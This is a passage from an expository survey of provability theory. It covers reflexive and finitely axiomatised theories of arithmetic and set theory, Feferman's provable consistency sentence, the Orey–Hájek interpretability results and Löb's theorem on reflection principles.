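1. PA proves Con(Tr_n). Suppose that a contradiction followed from sentences B₁, ..., B_k, all true according to Tr_n. Cut elimination would then give a derivation of "B₁, ..., B_k ⇒" in which no formula has complexity above n. Induction along this derivation, as in Mostowski's proof, shows that the sentences B₁, ..., B_k are not all true. Here k and the sentences themselves are variables, which does no harm because n is fixed and a single formula Tr_n covers them all.
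2. Now suppose that a set A of sentences of complexity at most n axiomatises a consistent extension of PA. Then Con(Tr_n) follows from A, and so do the axioms of IΣ1. IΣ1 is finitely axiomatisable and proofs are finite, so finitely many members of A suffice. Let α be the conjunction of these members. Joining sentences with "and" does not nest their quantifiers, so α also has complexity at most n.
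3. IΣ1 proves Tr_n(φ) ↔ φ for each sentence φ of complexity at most n. So Tr_n(α) follows from α. Since Con(Tr_n) follows from α too, so does Con(α).
4. The single sentence α is consistent and contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem, and yet it proves its own consistency. That is impossible.

These steps don't require A to be computable, because they apply Gödel's theorem only to α. The proof also identifies a specific theorem of PA, Con(Tr_n), that the true sentences of complexity at most n do not imply, provided that n is large enough to cover the axioms of IΣ1.

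Also in 1961, Richard Montague published a similar result for theories in other languages. His theorem covers theories that can code finite sequences of their own objects and prove induction over the natural numbers for every formula of their language. Enayat and Visser give Zermelo's set theory and full second-order arithmetic as examples.

### Weaker theories and complete theories

Many theories weaker than PA have axioms of bounded complexity. IΣ1, for example, has a finite list of them. Steffen Lempp and Dino Rossegger asked whether such a theory can also be complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. The question arose from *The Borel complexity of the class of models of first-order theories* (Andrews, Gonzalez, Lempp and colleagues, 2024), which studies how hard it is to describe the class of models of a complete theory. The paper shows that this class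 reaches a certain level of complexity, beyond all the finite levels, exactly when the theory has no set of axioms of bounded complexity.

Enayat and Visser showed that a consistent theory cannot be complete if it proves everything in IΔ0 + Exp and all its axioms are Σn for some fixed n. IΔ0 + Exp is a weak theory that has induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded, and an axiom that powers of 2 always exist. Like Rabin's theorem, the result does not require the axioms to be mechanically recognisable.

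So weak a theory may not be able to prove Con(Tr_n), so we cannot use the argument above. Enayat and Visser instead use a device that J. Barkley Rosser introduced to strengthen Gödel's first theorem. Suppose T is such a theory and is complete, and let Tr_n now be truth for Σn sentences. Let ρ(ψ) be the formula "some number codes a proof of ψ from true Σn sentences, and no smaller number codes such a proof of ¬ψ".

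In any model of T, the axioms of T are true Σn sentences. If T proves ψ, an ordinary number codes a proof of ψ from these axioms. Every smaller number is also ordinary and cannot code a proof of ¬ψ from true Σn sentences, because ¬ψ is false in the model. So ρ(ψ) is true. If T proves ¬ψ instead, an ordinary number codes a proof of ¬ψ. Any number that satisfies "x codes a proof of ψ from true Σn sentences" must then be nonstandard, and therefore larger than the code of the proof of ¬ψ, so ρ(ψ) is false. Since T is complete, it proves either ψ or ¬ψ for every sentence ψ, and therefore proves ψ ↔ ρ(ψ). But then ρ defines truth for all sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Enayat and Visser report that Emil Jeřábek had already proved an abstract version of this result in an online answer in 2016.

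The result fails for some theories without the exponential axiom. In *Completions of Restricted Complexity I, Weak Arithmetical Theories*, Enayat, Łełyk and Visser (2025) constructed complete theories with Σn axioms. Their first example is the theory of the nonnegative polynomials in X with integer coefficients, ordered so that X is larger than every integer. These satisfy the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order, but not induction.

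The strongest theory for which they found such a completion has induction for formulas without quantifiers and the collection schema. Collection says that if each x below v has a y with φ(x, y), then some single number bounds suitable choices of y for all these x. This schema is strong enough that adding it to induction for formulas with only bounded quantifiers gives all of PA. It is still open whether such a completion exists for IΔ0, which has this bounded induction but neither collection nor the exponential axiom. Finding one with Σn axioms would settle an old question about whether IΔ0 can define truth for Σ1 formulas.

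### Changing the language

Rabin's and Ryll-Nardzewski's theorems say that the extension must have the same language as PA. New symbols can get around the bound on complexity. Enayat and Visser describe a general method, which goes back to Skolem in the 1920s. For every formula φ(x), add a new symbol P_φ, with axioms that make P_φ(x) equivalent to φ(x). Each of these axioms can be short, because it only has to relate P_φ to the symbols for the immediate parts of φ. The induction axiom for φ then becomes

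[P_φ(0) ∧ ∀x(P_φ(x) → P_φ(Sx))] → ∀x P_φ(x),

which is equally simple whatever φ is. There are still infinitely many axioms, and now infinitely many symbols as well.

With a second kind of variable, a finite list becomes possible. The theory ACA0 has variables x, y, z for numbers and X, Y, Z for sets of numbers. Its main axioms say that every arithmetical formula, meaning one that does not quantify over sets, defines a set. Induction then needs only one axiom:

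∀X[(0 ∈ X ∧ ∀x(x ∈ X → Sx ∈ X)) → ∀x(x ∈ X)].

Induction for an arithmetical formula φ follows from applying this axiom to the set of numbers that satisfy φ. Finitely many axioms are enough to prove that all such sets exist. We can take a finite list of basic axioms and add one saying that for every set X there is a set that records which Σ1 statements about X are true. Applying the added axiom to the sets it produces gives the sets that Σ2 formulas define, then those that Σ3 formulas define, and so on.

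ACA0 contains PA and proves exactly the same sentences about numbers alone. If PA does not prove such a sentence φ, then φ is false in some model of PA. We can extend this model by taking as its sets the collections of elements that arithmetical formulas can define, where the formulas may refer to particular elements. The induction axiom is true of these sets because PA has induction for every arithmetical formula. The other axioms are true because replacing the sets in a formula with their definitions turns it into a formula about numbers. The extended model is therefore a model of ACA0 in which φ is still false, so ACA0 does not prove φ either.

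ACA0 is thus consistent if PA is, and in that case it does not prove Con(ACA0), by Gödel's theorem. Since ACA0 has finitely many axioms, it is therefore not reflexive. It proves Con(F) for every finite part F of PA, but its own axioms quantify over sets. A truth definition that covers them must also quantify over sets, and ACA0 has no induction for such formulas. A theorem in *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* implies that adding induction for all formulas of second-order arithmetic gives a theory that proves Con(ACA0).

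### Sets and classes

The set theory ZF is related in the same way to NBG, which John von Neumann, Bernays and Gödel developed. ZF has infinitely many axioms because its replacement schema contains one for each formula. Each of these axioms states that if the formula assigns exactly one set to each member of a set, then the assigned sets form a set. NBG also has variables for classes, collections that may be too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. It can therefore state replacement as a single axiom about every class that is a function. Finitely many operations on classes, such as intersection and complement, produce every class that can be defined by a formula quantifying only over sets. Without the axiom of choice, NBG proves exactly the same sentences about sets as ZF. The proof adds definable classes to a model of ZF, just as the proof for ACA0 adds definable sets to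 a model of PA.

ZF is essentially reflexive because of a reflection theorem that Montague and Azriel Lévy proved around 1960. In ZF, every set belongs to some stage V_α. The first stage is empty, each successor stage consists of all subsets of the one before, and each limit stage contains everything in the earlier stages. The theorem states that for each sentence φ about sets, ZF proves that φ has the same truth value in some stage V_α as in the whole universe of sets.

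The proof constructs a stage that contains every witness φ needs, and it can start from any stage. Suppose that φ contains the phrase "there is an x such that ...", and that for some sets in the starting stage a suitable x, called a witness, appears only later. Replacement guarantees one later stage that contains a witness for every such choice of sets. The same step is repeated from that stage infinitely many times, and all the stages reached are combined into one. Any sets chosen from the combined stage had already appeared by some step, and the next step supplied any witness they needed.

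Let T be any consistent extension of ZF in the same language, and let A be the conjunction of finitely many of its axioms. T proves A, so it proves that A is true in some V_α. Since V_α is a set, ZF can define truth in V_α for all formulas at once and prove that logical inference preserves it. So T proves Con(A). This argument needs neither cut elimination nor a bound on complexity, because every line of a derivation, however complex, is true or false in V_α. Tarski's theorem does not rule out this definition, since truth in V_α is not truth in the whole universe. However, the choice of α depends on A. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that a single V_α satisfies all its axioms, because it would then prove its own consistency.

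By the same reasoning as for PA, no finite list axiomatises ZF or any consistent extension of it in the same language. NBG has a finite list of axioms and, if it is consistent, does not prove Con(NBG). Classes alone do not make a finite list possible, since Kelley–Morse theory has them too. Unlike NBG, it lets formulas that quantify over classes define new classes, which gives it induction over the natural numbers for every formula of its language. Enayat and Visser include it among the theories that Montague's result covers, and no finite list axiomatises it if it is consistent.

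### A reflexive theory that is not essentially reflexive

PRA was an example of a reflexive theory with an extension that is not reflexive. Another can be built in the language of PA itself, by adding one consistency sentence after another to IΣ1:

- C₁ is Con(IΣ1).
- C₂ is Con(IΣ1 + C₁).
- C₃ is Con(IΣ1 + C₁ + C₂), and so on.

Let R be IΣ1 together with all these sentences. Any finite part F of R contains only finitely many of them, say none beyond C_k. The next sentence, C_{k+1}, is the axiom of R stating that IΣ1 + C₁ + ... + C_k is consistent. It implies Con(F), so R is reflexive.

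All of R lies inside IΣ2. The proof of Con(IΣ1) in IΣ2 still works if one adds a Π1 sentence π as an axiom. A derivation of a contradiction from IΣ1 and π need only contain Σ1 formulas, π and their parts, and IΣ2 has enough induction to follow truth through it. So for every Π1 sentence π, IΣ2 proves

π → Con(IΣ1 + π).

IΣ2 proves C₁, which is a Π1 sentence. With C₁ as π, it also proves C₂. The conjunction C₁ ∧ C₂ is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so with this as π, IΣ2 proves C₃. Repeating this step shows that IΣ2 proves every C_k.

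IΣ2 is therefore an extension of R in the same language. It is finitely axiomatisable, so if it is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency and is not reflexive. Hence R is not essentially reflexive. Reflexivity alone is also not enough for Rabin's theorem, since R is reflexive but its axioms, those of IΣ1 and a series of Π1 sentences, all have bounded complexity.

A consistent theory with finitely many axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem is never reflexive. Theories without a finite axiomatisation are not always reflexive, but Joosten remarks that most natural ones are. *Enayat Theories* (2019) lists PRA, PA and ZF as reflexive, and ACA0 and NBG (which it calls GB) as finitely axiomatised. Every theory in the table is assumed to be consistent.

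| Theory | Finitely axiomatised? | Reflexive? | Essentially reflexive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Yes | No | No | Q does not prove Con(Q) |
| IΣ1 | Yes | No | No | IΣ1 does not prove Con(IΣ1), though IΣ2 does |
| PRA | No | Yes | No | Adding Σ1 induction gives an extension that is not reflexive |
| PA | No | Yes | Yes | PA has partial truth definitions and induction for every formula |
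| ACA0 | Yes | No | No | ACA0 has no induction for formulas that quantify over sets |
| ZF | No | Yes | Yes | Some stage V_α satisfies any given finite part |
| NBG | Yes | No | No | Formulas that quantify over classes need not define classes |

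## Feferman's provable consistency statement and interpretations between theories (1960–1990)

PA proves Con(PA|n) for each ordinary number n. In 1960 the logician Solomon Feferman used these proofs to construct a single sentence that PA proves and that looks like a statement of PA's consistency.

In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman traces the idea to a paper by Hao Wang that he reviewed while serving in the US Army in the 1950s. Wang's results referred to the sentence Con(T) for theories T in general. But many arithmetic formulas can describe the same set of axioms, and PA may be unable to prove two such formulas equivalent, so the axioms alone do not determine one sentence Con(T). In *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960), Feferman kept the formalisation of logical inference fixed and varied only the formula that describes the axioms.

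### A list that stops before it becomes inconsistent

The usual description of PA's axioms says only that x codes an axiom of PA. Feferman's description adds a test. Let Ax*(x) be the formula

"for some n, x codes the nth axiom of PA, and Con(PA|n)".

Let Con* be the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0=1 from axioms that satisfy Ax*".

If PA is consistent, then every PA|n is consistent too, so Ax* describes exactly the axioms of PA. For each particular n, PA proves Con(PA|n) by Mostowski's theorem, and therefore proves that the nth axiom satisfies Ax*.

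PA proves Con* as follows. Suppose some proof of 0=1 uses only axioms that satisfy Ax*, and let the nth axiom of PA be the last one on the list that it uses. (It must use at least one, since PA proves that logic alone is consistent.) The nth axiom satisfies Ax*, so PA|n is consistent. But all the axioms in the proof are among the first n, so the proof derives 0=1 from PA|n, which is a contradiction.

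Only the first argument needs reflexivity. IΣ1 can prove the corresponding sentence about its own finite list of axioms, but it cannot prove that the last axiom on the list passes the test, because that would amount to proving Con(IΣ1).

Auerbach (1985), in *Intensionality and the Gödel Theorems*, suggests roughly reading such a sentence for PA as "the largest consistent subsystem of PA is consistent". That is easy to prove, but it supports the consistency of PA only if the largest consistent subsystem is PA itself, which PA cannot prove. In a model of PA + ¬Con(PA), the list of axioms satisfying Ax* contains every ordinary axiom of PA but stops at some nonstandard position.

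### Why Gödel's theorem still holds

Feferman also proved a general version of Gödel's second theorem. If T is a consistent extension of PA and a Σ1 formula describes its axioms, then T does not prove the consistency sentence built from that formula. The theorem does not apply to Ax* because the test in Ax*, Con(PA|n), is a Π1 condition.

Let Pr*(φ) mean that φ has a proof from axioms that satisfy Ax*. Cheng notes that Pr* satisfies the derivability conditions D1 and D2 but not D3. For D3, PA would have to prove that whenever φ has such a proof, the axioms satisfying Ax* also prove Pr*(φ). A calculation can verify the steps of the proof, but verifying that the nth axiom satisfies Ax* requires a proof of Con(PA|n), which needs axioms beyond the first n. PA cannot rule out that the nth axiom is the last to satisfy Ax*, in which case those further axioms are unavailable.

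The consistency sentence can remain unprovable even when D3 fails. Cheng describes an example, due to Taishi Kurahashi, that uses a Σ2 definition of the axioms.

PA proves Con* but not Con(PA), although both concern the same axioms. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) concludes from Feferman's example that the second theorem needs a more careful formulation. Feferman later noticed a restriction on such examples that he had overlooked in 1960. Suppose that PA is sound, that δ(x) describes its axioms, and that some finite part S of PA proves δ for each axiom and for nothing else. Then PA does not prove the consistency sentence built from δ. The proof replaces δ(x) with "S proves δ(x)". This is a Σ1 description of the same axioms, so PA does not prove the consistency sentence built from it. PA does prove that whatever satisfies the new description also satisfies δ, because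 S is finite and a partial truth definition covers the formulas involved. The consistency sentence for δ therefore implies the new one, so PA cannot prove the sentence for δ either.

Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann later used a different test, based on a function F that grows so fast that PA cannot prove F(n) exists for every n, although it proves this for each particular n. Their "slow" consistency sentence is the statement that IΣn is consistent for every n at which F has a value. The condition "F(n) has a value" is Σ1, unlike Feferman's test, and PA does not prove the slow consistency sentence. But Cheng reports that adding this sentence to PA gives a theory strictly weaker than PA + Con(PA).

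### Rosser's trick

Another way to obtain a provable consistency sentence is to change the definition of a proof and leave the description of the axioms alone. A number x is a Rosser proof of φ if x codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If PA is consistent, Rosser proofs are exactly the ordinary proofs. But PA can prove that 0=1 has no Rosser proof. Let k be the code of a proof of 0≠1. PA can prove case by case that no number up to k codes a proof of 0=1, and no number above k can be a Rosser proof of 0=1 because the smaller number k codes a proof of 0≠1.

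Mostowski had an even simpler example, "x codes a proof of φ and does not code a proof of 0=1". By definition, nothing is a proof of 0=1 in this sense. Both examples yield Σ1 provability predicates, so a Σ1 form is not enough for Gödel's theorem if one may also change the definition of a proof. Mostowski's predicate satisfies D1 and D3 but not D2. If PA could prove D2 for it, PA could also prove that 0=0 → 0=1 is not provable in this sense, because 0=0 is provable and 0=1 is not. But an inconsistent PA would prove 0=0 → 0=1, so PA would have proved Con(PA).

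### Which sentences express consistency

The examples raise the question of what makes a sentence of arithmetic a statement of PA's consistency. Georg Kreisel thought Feferman had exaggerated the difficulty. At a conference at Cornell in 1957 he played down the supposed ambiguity in Wang's results, and for years afterwards he urged Feferman to look for "canonical" descriptions of theories instead of studying unnatural ones. Feferman eventually granted that Kreisel had a point. In papers of 1982 and 1989 he proposed describing a formal system as logicians present it, by rules that generate its formulas, axioms and proofs step by step.

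Auerbach asks what must be added to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to reach its usual reading, that a consistent theory proves no sentence expressing its own consistency. If a sentence expresses the consistency of PA whenever it uses a formula true of exactly the right proofs, then Con* does so, and the usual reading is false because PA proves Con*. He concludes that what a sentence expresses depends on how it presents the axioms and proofs, not only on which numbers satisfy its formulas.

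In *On Interpreting Gödel's Second Theorem*, Detlefsen criticises the most common philosophical readings of the theorem and doubts that they can be repaired. According to Visser, Detlefsen has insisted that a refutation of Hilbert's programme must show that *no* sentence expressing consistency is provable. Showing that the standard sentence is unprovable would then not be enough, and anyone who appeals to the derivability conditions must explain why a sentence that violates them does not express consistency. *How to Say Things with Formalisms* (1992) responds to this challenge by defending the conditions as part of what it means to express provability.

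The objection to Feferman's Con* is strong, because to conclude from it that PA is consistent, one must know that all of PA's axioms satisfy Ax*. This is the statement "for every n, Con(PA|n)", which is equivalent to Con(PA). Rosser's case is less clear. Mathematicians could decide to accept a theorem only after checking that no smaller number codes a proof of its negation, and PA proves that they would never accept 0=1. But every Rosser predicate fails to satisfy at least one of D2 and D3. Where D2 fails, they could not rely on accepting ψ after accepting φ and φ → ψ, and would have to search again after each inference, which is quite far from how anyone uses a proof. *Second Thoughts on Gödel's Second Theorem* argues that logicians have underestimated the role of D2 because it looks so easy to prove.

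Visser has looked for a version of the theorem that does not depend on such choices. According to Cheng, Visser showed that the consistency statement is unique, up to equivalence in IΔ0 + Exp, for finitely axiomatised theories that can code finite sequences of their own objects. Cheng calls the problem open for theories with infinitely many axioms, such as PA.

### Interpreting one theory in another

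Feferman's description turned out to be most useful for comparing theories. An interpretation of a theory S in a theory T translates the language of S into the language of T. It uses one formula of T to define the domain, which is the collection of objects S is to be about, and a formula of T to translate each symbol of S. Quantifiers are restricted to the domain, so "for every x" becomes "for every x in the domain". T interprets S if T proves the translation of every axiom of S.

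For example, let S be the theory of a linear order ≺ with a last element but no first one. To interpret S in PA, let the domain be the nonzero numbers, and translate x ≺ y as y < x. The axiom "there is an x such that every other y satisfies y ≺ x" becomes "there is an x ≠ 0 such that every other y ≠ 0 satisfies x < y". PA proves this, since 1 is such a number. The axiom that there is no first element becomes "every nonzero number has a larger one".

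If T interprets S, a contradiction in S would translate into a contradiction in T, because the translation preserves logical inference. So if T is consistent, S is consistent too.

Gödel's completeness theorem gives a general method for constructing interpretations. Hilbert and Bernays formalised a version of the theorem in arithmetic in 1939, Wang extended it to infinite sets of axioms, and Feferman stated it precisely. Suppose T extends PA, and T proves of each axiom of S that it satisfies a formula δ. If T also proves that no contradiction follows from the sentences satisfying δ, then T interprets S.

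The proof formalises a construction by Leon Henkin in T. The construction adds to the language of S a name for a witness to each "there is" sentence. It then goes through all the sentences in order, adding each one to a set if it is consistent with what is already there, and adding its negation if not. No algorithm can carry out the construction, but a formula of arithmetic can define the resulting set. The domain of the interpretation consists of the names, with one name chosen for each object, and a relation holds between names if the set contains the sentence stating that it does. T proves that the set contains each axiom of S, so it proves the translation of each axiom.

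Nothing in this construction requires δ to be Σ1 or to satisfy D3, so δ can be a description like Feferman's.

### Orey's theorem

Feferman's 1960 paper includes a theorem by Steven Orey. Let T be a reflexive theory that extends PA, let S be any theory with mechanically recognisable axioms, and let S|n be the first n axioms of S. If T proves Con(S|n) for each n, then T interprets S.

T need not prove Con(S). Let S* contain the nth axiom of S exactly when S|n is consistent. T proves that S* is consistent by the same argument that proved Con*. For each n, T also proves Con(S|n), and hence that the nth axiom of S belongs to S*. The Henkin construction for S* therefore gives an interpretation of S in T.

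This direction works for any extension T of PA, but the converse needs T to be reflexive. If T interprets S, then the translations of the first n axioms of S, written S|n, follow from some finite part F of T. T can verify these finitely many proofs, so it proves that a contradiction in S|n would give a contradiction in F. Since T is reflexive, it proves Con(F), and therefore Con(S|n). It follows that T interprets S if it interprets each finite part of S, even if those interpretations are unrelated.

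PA does not interpret ACA0, although the two theories prove the same sentences about numbers. ACA0 is finitely axiomatised, so if PA interpreted it, PA would prove Con(ACA0) and hence Con(PA). For the same reason ZF, if consistent, does not interpret NBG.

### The Orey–Hájek characterisation

For theories T and S that both extend PA in the same language and have mechanically recognisable axioms, the following three statements are equivalent:

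- (a) T interprets S.
- (b) For each n, T proves Con(S|n).
- (c) T proves every Π1 sentence that S proves.

Orey's theorem and its converse show that (a) and (b) are equivalent. Condition (c) implies (b) because S is reflexive, so it proves Con(S|n) for every n. These sentences are Π1, so by (c) T proves them too.

For the step from (b) to (c), suppose that S proves a Π1 sentence π. Then S|n proves π for some n, which we can choose large enough for S|n to prove every true Σ1 sentence. We now argue in T. If π were false, ¬π would be equivalent to a true Σ1 sentence, so S|n would prove ¬π as well as π. But S|n is consistent by (b), so π is true.

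The equivalence can fail for weaker theories. Joosten gives the example of PRA and IΣ1. PRA proves every Π1 sentence that IΣ1 proves, but IΣ1 is not reflexive, so the argument from (c) to (b) does not apply, and (b) is false.

### PA interprets PA + ¬Con(PA)

Let U again be PA + ¬Con(PA). By Orey's theorem, PA interprets U if it proves each finite part of U consistent. Let A be the conjunction of the first n axioms of PA and ¬Con(PA). PA proves Con(A) by considering two cases:

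1. Suppose Con(PA). PA can formalise the proof of Gödel's second theorem, so it follows that PA does not prove Con(PA). Then U is consistent, and so is A.
2. Suppose ¬Con(PA). Then A holds, because PA proves its other conjuncts. PA also proves A → Con(A), so Con(A) follows.

Per Lindström found a shorter proof that turns the two cases directly into an interpretation. If Con(PA) holds, U is consistent and the Henkin construction interprets it. If ¬Con(PA) holds, every sentence can be left as it is. The translation of a sentence φ is then "either Con(PA) and φ holds in the Henkin construction, or ¬Con(PA) and φ". This proof does not use reflexivity. Feferman had used Ax* in his proof, and when Lindström showed him the shorter one in 1996, he remarked that he might never have thought of unnatural descriptions if he had known it when he proved the result.

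By (c), U proves no Π1 sentence that PA does not already prove. If someone derived Goldbach's conjecture in PA from the assumption that PA is inconsistent, for instance, PA would also prove it without that assumption. By contrast, PA does not interpret PA + Con(PA), because Con(PA) is a true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove.

In 1985 Pavel Pudlák proved a much more general result. As Cheng states it, no consistent theory S with mechanically recognisable axioms interprets Q + Con(S). So S cannot recover its consistency statement even by reinterpreting what the numbers are. Visser asks whether this version satisfies Detlefsen's demand, since it still refers to sentences that presumably express consistency. The result is false if Con* replaces Con(PA), because PA proves Con*.

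### The logics ILM and ILP

Logicians study the general laws of provability by writing □A for "T proves A". Interpretability logic adds A ▷ B for "T + A interprets T + B". Some laws hold for all the theories considered here. For example, A ▷ B and B ▷ C imply A ▷ C, because the two translations can be composed. Another such law is that T + Con(T + A) interprets T + A, which follows from the Henkin construction. Other laws depend on whether T is essentially reflexive or finitely axiomatised.

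The logic for essentially reflexive theories such as PA is ILM. Beyond the common laws, it has the axiom

(A ▷ B) → ((A ∧ □C) ▷ (B ∧ □C)).

For finitely axiomatised theories the logic is ILP, which has this axiom instead:

(A ▷ B) → □(A ▷ B).

Visser proved in 1990 that ILP contains all the general laws for sound, finitely axiomatised theories of sufficient strength. Alessandro Berarducci and V. Yu. Shavrukov independently proved the corresponding result for ILM and PA at about the same time.

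The axiom of ILP holds for a theory T with finitely many axioms because a translation and a proof of each translated axiom are enough to establish A ▷ B. Together these are finite and can be checked by a calculation in T, so if they exist, T proves that they do. PA has infinitely many axioms, so an interpretation requires infinitely many proofs, and no finite calculation confirms that they all exist.

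The axiom of ILM holds for PA because of induction. An interpretation of PA + B in PA + A defines, inside any model M of PA + A, a model N of PA + B. We can match 0 in M with 0 in N, 1 with 1, and so on. By induction in M, every element of M has a match, so N begins with a copy of M, though it may continue further. If an element of M codes a proof of C, its copy in N does too. So if □C is true in M, it is also true in N, and the same interpretation still works when □C is added to both theories.

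ACA0 has no induction for formulas that quantify over sets, and the formula that matches the elements of M with those of N may quantify over sets. Joosten explains that in that case a lemma of Pudlák's still guarantees a match for an initial segment of M, but the code of the proof of C may lie outside that segment.

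## Reflection principles: from trusting each part to trusting the whole (1955 onward)

A consistent theory can still prove false sentences. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, and PA even interprets it, but it proves the false sentence ¬Con(PA). Someone who trusts a theory believes that everything it proves is true, which is more than believing it consistent. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences, so "every theorem of PA is true" cannot be stated in the language of arithmetic. A schema can still express this belief, one sentence or formula at a time.

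### Local and uniform reflection

The local reflection schema for a theory T has one axiom for each sentence φ:

Pr_T(φ) → φ.

The uniform reflection schema has one axiom for each formula φ(x):

∀x(Pr_T(φ(x)) → φ(x)).

Here Pr_T(φ(x)) means that T proves the sentence obtained by replacing x in φ(x) with the numeral for x. Nogina (2014) reports in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* that Rosser and Alan Turing introduced reflection principles in the 1930s.

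Each schema implies Con(T). When φ is 0=1, local reflection gives Pr_T(0=1) → 0=1. Since 0=1 is refutable, ¬Pr_T(0=1) follows. Uniform reflection also includes this axiom, because φ(x) need not contain x.

For Π1 sentences the converse also holds. Suppose T proved Goldbach's conjecture and the conjecture were false. Some even number would then be a counterexample, T could prove this by calculation, and T would be inconsistent. So Con(T) implies Pr_T(φ) → φ whenever φ is Π1.

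For other sentences, reflection goes beyond consistency. If φ is the Σ1 sentence ¬Con(PA), the contrapositive of its reflection axiom is Con(PA) → Con(PA + Con(PA)). Local reflection for PA proves Con(PA), so it also proves Con(PA + Con(PA)), and the same argument gives the next iteration. Nogina shows that local reflection proves every finite iteration of consistency, and that no finite iteration implies local reflection.

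Uniform reflection also bridges the gap between "each" and "all". PA proves the sentence "for all n, PA proves Con(PA|n)", but not "for all n, Con(PA|n)". Uniform reflection for the formula Con(PA|x) leads directly from the first to the second. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, gives an equivalent form of the schema that has just this shape:

∀x Pr_T(φ(x)) → ∀x φ(x).

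We can derive uniform reflection by applying this form to the formula "if y codes a proof of φ(x), then φ(x)". T proves every numerical case, because if y codes such a proof, T proves φ(x), and if it doesn't, T can verify that by calculation. So the formula holds for all x and y, which is uniform reflection for φ.

If PA is sound, uniform reflection for PA is strictly stronger than local reflection. Local reflection follows from PA together with all true Π1 sentences. If PA proves φ, it also proves Pr_PA(φ) → φ. If PA does not prove φ, then ¬Pr_PA(φ) is a true Π1 sentence, which implies Pr_PA(φ) → φ.

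Uniform reflection does not follow from these sentences. Let Tr(x) define truth for Π1 sentences, and apply uniform reflection to the formula ¬Tr(x). The result implies that PA refutes no true Π1 sentence. Suppose PA could prove this using finitely many true Π1 sentences, and let π be their conjunction. PA + π proves that π is true, so it would prove that PA does not refute π, which is equivalent to Con(PA + π). By Gödel's second theorem, PA + π would then be inconsistent, which is impossible because all its axioms are true.

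The same argument works with truth for Πn sentences, for any n. Adding a set of sentences of bounded complexity to PA never yields a consistent theory that proves uniform reflection for PA. Results of this kind go back to Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy in 1968, and Kolmakov calls them the unboundedness theorems.

### Löb's theorem

If PA is consistent, it does not prove the reflection axiom for 0=1. In 1955 Martin Löb determined exactly which of its own reflection axioms a theory can prove. Leon Henkin had asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to Pr_T(H) and so, in a sense, asserts its own provability. Löb answered yes by proving a general theorem: if T proves Pr_T(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

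Let T satisfy the derivability conditions D1 to D3, and suppose that T proves Pr_T(φ) → φ. Gödel's diagonal construction supplies a sentence ψ for which T proves

ψ ↔ (Pr_T(ψ) → φ).

1. From the equivalence, T proves ψ → (Pr_T(ψ) → φ).
2. By D1, T proves that the sentence in step 1 is provable. Two uses of D2 then give Pr_T(ψ) → (Pr_T(Pr_T(ψ)) → Pr_T(φ)).
3. By D3, T proves Pr_T(ψ) → Pr_T(Pr_T(ψ)). Together with step 2 this gives Pr_T(ψ) → Pr_T(φ).
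4. By assumption T proves Pr_T(φ) → φ, so it proves Pr_T(ψ) → φ.
5. The sentence in step 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so T proves ψ.
6. By D1, T proves Pr_T(ψ), and step 4 then gives φ.

When φ is 0=1, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second theorem: if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0=1. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that Löb's theorem is little more than Gödel's theorem applied to T + ¬φ. If T proves Pr_T(φ) → φ, then T + ¬φ proves ¬Pr_T(φ). Since T proves φ exactly when T + ¬φ is inconsistent, ¬Pr_T(φ) means that T + ¬φ is consistent. T + ¬φ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and T proves φ.

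Most mathematicians would readily accept that if PA proves the twin prime conjecture, then the conjecture is true, even though they have no proof of it. But PA proves this conditional only if it proves the conjecture itself.

The obstacle lies in the words "there is a proof", since for any particular number t, PA does prove that if t codes a proof of φ, then φ. The reflection axiom is also stronger than a rule, due to Rohit Parikh, that allows one to infer φ once Pr_PA(φ) has been proved. If PA is sound, adding this rule yields no new theorems, because whenever PA proves Pr_PA(φ), it also proves φ. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* notes that the rule does make some proofs much shorter. The axiom is stronger because one can use it when Pr_PA(φ) is only a supposition.

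### Reflection for each finite part

By contrast, PA proves every axiom of uniform reflection for each finite part F of PA, and so proves Pr_F(φ) → φ even for sentences φ that PA cannot decide.

A small change to the truth-definition proof of Con(F) shows this. Let A be the conjunction of the axioms in F, let φ(x) be any formula, and choose n at least as large as the complexity of both. If F proves φ(k), the line "A ⇒ φ(k)" has a derivation, where the earlier proof had "A ⇒". By the same cut elimination and induction, PA proves that if A is true according to Tr_n, so is φ(k). PA proves A, so φ(k) follows.

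Nothing here depends on which number k is, so PA proves ∀x(Pr_F(φ(x)) → φ(x)). Con(F) is the case where φ is 0=1.

Let φ be the twin prime conjecture. For each n, PA proves "if PA|n proves φ, then φ". Any proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so together these conditionals cover every proof that anyone could write down. Yet the single sentence "for all n, if PA|n proves φ, then φ" is equivalent to Pr_PA(φ) → φ, which PA proves only if it proves φ. The same holds for every sentence φ in the language of PA, so PA proves that each of its finite parts can be trusted on φ, but proves this of the whole theory only if it already proves φ.

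A consistent, finitely axiomatised theory such as IΣ1 cannot prove the reflection principle for every one of its finite parts, because its full list of axioms is one of them and Löb's theorem rules out a proof for that list.

### Induction as trust in a weak theory

Kreisel and Lévy found that adding uniform reflection for elementary arithmetic (EA) to EA gives exactly PA, so reflection can replace the full induction schema. EA is IΔ0 + Exp with a symbol for powers, so it has induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues, 2015) states the theorem with PRA in place of EA.

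One half of the theorem is the result about finite parts, because EA has a finite axiomatisation and PA contains it. The other half, that reflection yields induction, has a short proof, which Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2019), in *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth*, set out. Take any formula φ(x). For each number n, EA proves

[φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x + 1))] → φ(n),

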